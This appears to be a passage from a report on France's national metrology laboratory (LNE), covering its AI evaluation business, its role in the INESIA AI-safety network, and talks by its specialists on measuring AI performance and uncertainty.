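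The LNE's commercial AI work stalled in the same year, as some public contracts ended and it could not replace them. It told the inspectors that this business had not met expectations because public authorities asked for its AI expertise more than companies did. De Mercey and Pillet added that the AI Act had left companies, particularly small ones, uncertain and so less inclined to pay for tests. They concluded that the LNE was "at a crossroads" in AI. The 2019 inspection had advised it to expand research and sales together, but it had followed that advice mainly in research.

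Companies may plausibly have waited because a firm has little reason to buy an assessment before it knows what the law requires. That doesn't fully explain 2024, when the immediate loss came from public clients. The LNE's AI business seems to have depended on the state even for work classed as commercial. The EU facilities may also have limited full-price sales by offering some companies subsidised tests, although the inspectors do not raise this.

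The LNE responded by reviewing its AI strategy and planning to look for more customers for Immersion. It now explains AI regulation and testing to start-ups through a partnership with French Tech Paris Saclay, a local start-up network, and holds information sessions with chambers of commerce. It has kept its ambitions in AI, and Excellence 2030 lists AI evaluation among the growing activities for which the LNE expects to hire.

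In 2025 most of the LNE's new AI work again came from publicly funded projects. The laboratory joined LLMs4EU, a European project on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The LNE is helping to organise the project's network of test centres, so that companies in fields such as energy and tourism can build models that work in Europe's many languages and comply with EU law.

The LNE also started five years of work on ARCHER, a project funded by the European Defence Fund. Three European consortia are competing to build language systems for military use. The systems must transcribe recordings, read text in images, translate, and identify subjects or situations. Rare languages and background noise make these tasks harder. The LNE helps define the measurements and analyse the results. It held a trial round in 2025 to check the procedure, and the first real evaluation was due to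 begin in 2026.

These projects suggest that research demand has held up, but they do not show that companies have started to buy. The record €7.4 million in research contracts for 2025 covers every field, from quantum technology to pollution, and AI's share is unclear. AI sales for 2025 and 2026 are unconfirmed.

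## INESIA and Grenon's public statements on AI

In 2018 Villani wanted the LNE to be France's authority for evaluating AI. Since January 2025 it has instead been one of four technical members of INESIA (*Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*), a network that two government departments steer.

### How INESIA is organised

Clara Chappaz, the secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025, shortly before an international AI summit in Paris. Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, linked the launch to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which France, the EU and several other countries backed "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. The French announcement emphasized national security more.

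INESIA is not a separate legal body, so it can't employ people or sign contracts itself, and its members have to do the work with their own staff. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE) steer it. Its technical members are the LNE, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a state unit with expertise in digital regulation.

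Grenon is therefore in charge of what the LNE's staff contribute, but not of INESIA's programme. The DGE, which helps set INESIA's priorities, also supervises the LNE on behalf of the industry ministry.

*On the importance of a national AI strategy*, Inria's interview with Fabien Le Voyer and Karteek Alahari, traces INESIA to more than a year of joint work between Inria, the LNE, PEReN and ANSSI. The launch gave this work a common strategy and a name that foreign partners could recognise. INESIA was also to be France's contribution to the international network of AI safety institutes, which governments have set up to study and test advanced AI. LNE (2025) counted ten of these institutes, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya.

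The arrangement was quick to set up and avoided duplicating existing laboratories. But it makes INESIA's results hard to attribute, because a publication may be the work of one member, several or all four.

### Tasks and funding

According to de Mercey and Pillet, INESIA's three tasks are to analyse systemic risks to national security, to help put AI regulation into practice, and to evaluate the performance and reliability of AI models. The LNE's list begins with reliability and performance, and has "securing advanced models" in place of systemic risks. The task the LNE lists first is the one closest to its existing work, though the difference between the lists may be only one of wording.

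The LNE cited more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems as evidence of its experience. Avrin had counted more than 950 in 2021, thirteen years after the work began, an average of about 73 a year. Another 550 in the four years to February 2025 would average nearly 140 a year. Both totals are rounded minimums, and the LNE may have changed how it counts, but its AI testing appears to have grown considerably during the second half of Grenon's tenure. The figure in the March 2024 sales leaflet was probably out of date.

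INESIA was to be funded by existing programmes under France 2030, the state's investment plan. The main one was a "grand challenge" on AI evaluation with a budget of €36 million, none of which had been spent when the inspectors wrote. That budget covers the whole challenge, not just INESIA, and it is unclear how much the LNE will receive.

Some France 2030 money for AI evaluation has since gone to Inria. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. Inria runs it as the state's programme agency for digital research. The programme may draw on the €36 million, but this is unconfirmed.

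The LNE may have a part in the new "AI Evaluation" programme. According to LNE's *AI* (2024), the partnership agreement with Inria was meant to lead to a programme of that name, but Inria is the only institution that LaLIST names.

### Comparing language models across languages

In 2024 the LNE contributed to a project that was intended to become part of INESIA. The project compared how well large language models perform in different languages. A model trained mostly on English text may give worse answers in French, and an average score across languages would hide this.

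A fair comparison requires tasks of equal difficulty and equally strict scoring in every language. A poor translation of the questions, for example, could make a capable model look weak. The LNE had dealt with such problems for years when scoring translation and speech recognition systems, so the project suited it well. De Mercey and Pillet do not name the models or languages, and the results are unconfirmed.

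In early 2025 the LNE was still waiting for the SGDSN and the DGE to give it a roadmap. It is unclear when they did so, or whether they ever issued one as a single document. The delay mattered because the LNE's commercial AI work had just stalled and its managers could not yet know how much work INESIA would bring.

### What INESIA has produced

INESIA's four members published together soon after its launch, though not necessarily as INESIA. *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (February 2025), led by ANSSI, analysed the cybersecurity risks of AI for the Paris summit. The LNE, Inria and PEReN contributed, along with the data protection authority CNIL and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. Foreign partners, including the German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies, signed the English version. Because the analysis came out within a month of INESIA's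 launch, work on it had almost certainly started before the institute existed.

INESIA presented its own work at a science day on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described what INESIA published that day as its first publications. The article argued that France is far behind the United States and China in building AI models and is instead using the institute's expertise to gain influence over AI security.

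The work covered four subjects, which ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists:

- **Cybersecurity:** how far AI models can help someone attack an information system.
- **AI agents:** systems that carry out tasks with some independence. ANSSI repeats the description of the cybersecurity work here, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear what INESIA measured.
- **Biology and chemistry:** how much sensitive knowledge the models give out.
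- **Information manipulation:** where the models stand on competing narratives in public debate.

The state intends to use the results to advise on computer security, including how to deploy AI agents, and to detect foreign information manipulation. The results should also help in applying the AI Act.

The only technical report that ANSSI describes is about cybersecurity. It starts from the fact that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematics and carry out complex technical tasks. These abilities could also help defenders find vulnerabilities quickly, so an evaluator has to consider the benefits to both attackers and defenders.

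ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published this report without the LNE. That is not surprising, since the subject is ANSSI's speciality and the LNE had moved its cybersecurity certification to BYCYB the year before. The LNE's staff may have worked on the other three subjects. ANSSI says that INESIA brings together researchers and engineers from all four members, but does not say who worked on which subject.

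Still, every subject presented that day concerned national security rather than the reliability of factory robots or medical systems, which is much closer to what the LNE tests at LE.IA. INESIA may do such work without having presented it at a security event. So far, though, the LNE has been less visible in INESIA's published work than one would expect of a founding member.

This could change in 2027, when INESIA plans to strengthen its evaluation methods and work more closely with other French evaluators. The LNE has much to offer in both areas. INESIA also wants to follow up the diagnosis of AI incidents, cooperate more with foreign safety institutes, and develop French expertise in adversarial methods, in which testers try to make a system fail.

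### Grenon at the Académie des technologies

Grenon belongs to the Académie des technologies, a learned society for engineers and scientists. On 10 January 2024, four months before LE.IA Immersion opened, he introduced a session there on digital technology and metrology. He spoke only briefly and left the detail to three LNE specialists. *Métrologie appliquée au numérique et à l’innovation* (Grenon, 2024) is an edited transcript of the session, and each speaker approved their own part.

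Grenon presented AI and quantum technology as two parts of the digital transition that need metrology. He called uncertainty "consubstantial" with the discipline but did not develop the point himself.

During the discussion, someone asked how European-funded research could serve national sovereignty, and whether Germany's Fraunhofer institutes might take too much of the benefit. Félicien Schopfer, who runs the LNE's quantum programme, replied that the French state was paying for that programme. Grenon added that research takes place in international, European and French circles, the last of them highly confidential. He said the difficulty was to balance "fierce competition" against the need to share results.

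He made this statement about sovereignty in an exchange about quantum research, so it would be wrong to present it as his policy on AI. INESIA faces a similar choice, since it wants both sovereign expertise and closer cooperation with foreign institutes.

Neither of his contributions that day covered severe AI risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

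The LNE's announcement of its role in INESIA includes arguments about trust and describes the laboratory's mission as supporting innovation while protecting citizens. The announcement does not quote Grenon, so it is evidence of the LNE's position, though he presumably agrees with it.

### The arguments of the LNE's specialists

The Académie published the session under Grenon's name, but most of its arguments about AI came from Agnès Delaborde, who heads the LNE's AI evaluation department.

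Delaborde first asked what "performance" means. A system may tell dogs from cats correctly but break the rules of the trade that uses it, fail under attack, consume too much energy or do nothing for a company's productivity. The LNE wanted to consider all of these, so a single score is rarely enough.

She then compared AI testing with what metrology normally requires and found that it fell short in nearly every respect. No international unit existed for AI performance. Specialists disagreed about which reference methods to use. The OECD had started to catalogue the available measures, but some did not work in every case and others were hard to interpret. Testers can quantify how lighting affects a smart camera, but more often they don't know which factors matter, so they cannot quantify the uncertainty.

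Delaborde also pointed out that one can sometimes prove an answer from ChatGPT wrong, but that proving one right is much harder. The same problem would arise in any comparison of language models that includes open-ended questions.

The LNE responded by relying on tests. The alternative is to prove mathematically that a system will behave as required, but Delaborde considered this still a research subject that might not fully meet the needs of industrial regulation. Tests produce a usable score if the laboratory has calibrated its test bench, which is easier with a mechanical rig than with a simulation.

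Her department had also tried applying existing machine-safety standards to safety components that contain AI. She said the components could be certified if an assessor followed the standards literally, but that the standards left out many of the checks that AI needs. This is a reason for caution about certificates in general, since a product can comply with a standard that was not written for it.

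She also said the LNE had worked with the interior ministry on whether video surveillance systems for the Paris Olympics complied with the law, and on roadside radars for reserved traffic lanes.

Members of the audience were sceptical about the AI Act. One argued that AI only imitated examples, and that the LNE should instead measure the quality of the imitation. Delaborde replied that the LNE had started that way but now had to use the Act's definition of AI. When the questioner called this definition irrational, she agreed and said the laboratory had to adapt. She also accepted that some of the Act's requirements could not be measured as written, and expected the technical standards to supply the detail.

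Nicolas Fischer, who heads the LNE's work on data science and uncertainty, addressed uncertainty, which Grenon had called essential to metrology. An international guide sets out how to calculate it for physical measurements. The laboratory models the measurement, estimates the uncertainty of each input and calculates how these combine in the result. When it measures the acidity of seawater, for example, it combines the uncertainties in a sample's light absorption, temperature and salinity.

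A neural network can have millions of parameters, so the usual calculation becomes very difficult. Fischer's team concentrated on two sources of uncertainty in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples:

- **Input data:** Images may be noisy or corrupted. The usual approach assumes that the resulting errors follow a single bell curve, but this works poorly because networks respond to changes in their input in irregular ways. The team instead builds up a combination of several bell curves, which can follow a more complicated pattern of errors.
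- **Repeatability:** A network trained again on the same task may give different answers. Ideally, one would train it 1,000 or 10,000 times and measure the spread, but each run can take days. At three days a run, even 1,000 runs in sequence would take more than eight years. The team's shortcut is to start from one solution and search nearby for others, which avoids most of the retraining.

The aim is for a network that analyses a tumour scan to give the probability that its diagnosis is correct. Fischer said the team still had to develop a framework covering all the sources of uncertainty together, and that the calculations had to be fast enough for industry to use. His examples were mainly images and medical signals, and it is unclear how well the methods would work on the large language models that INESIA now has to evaluate.
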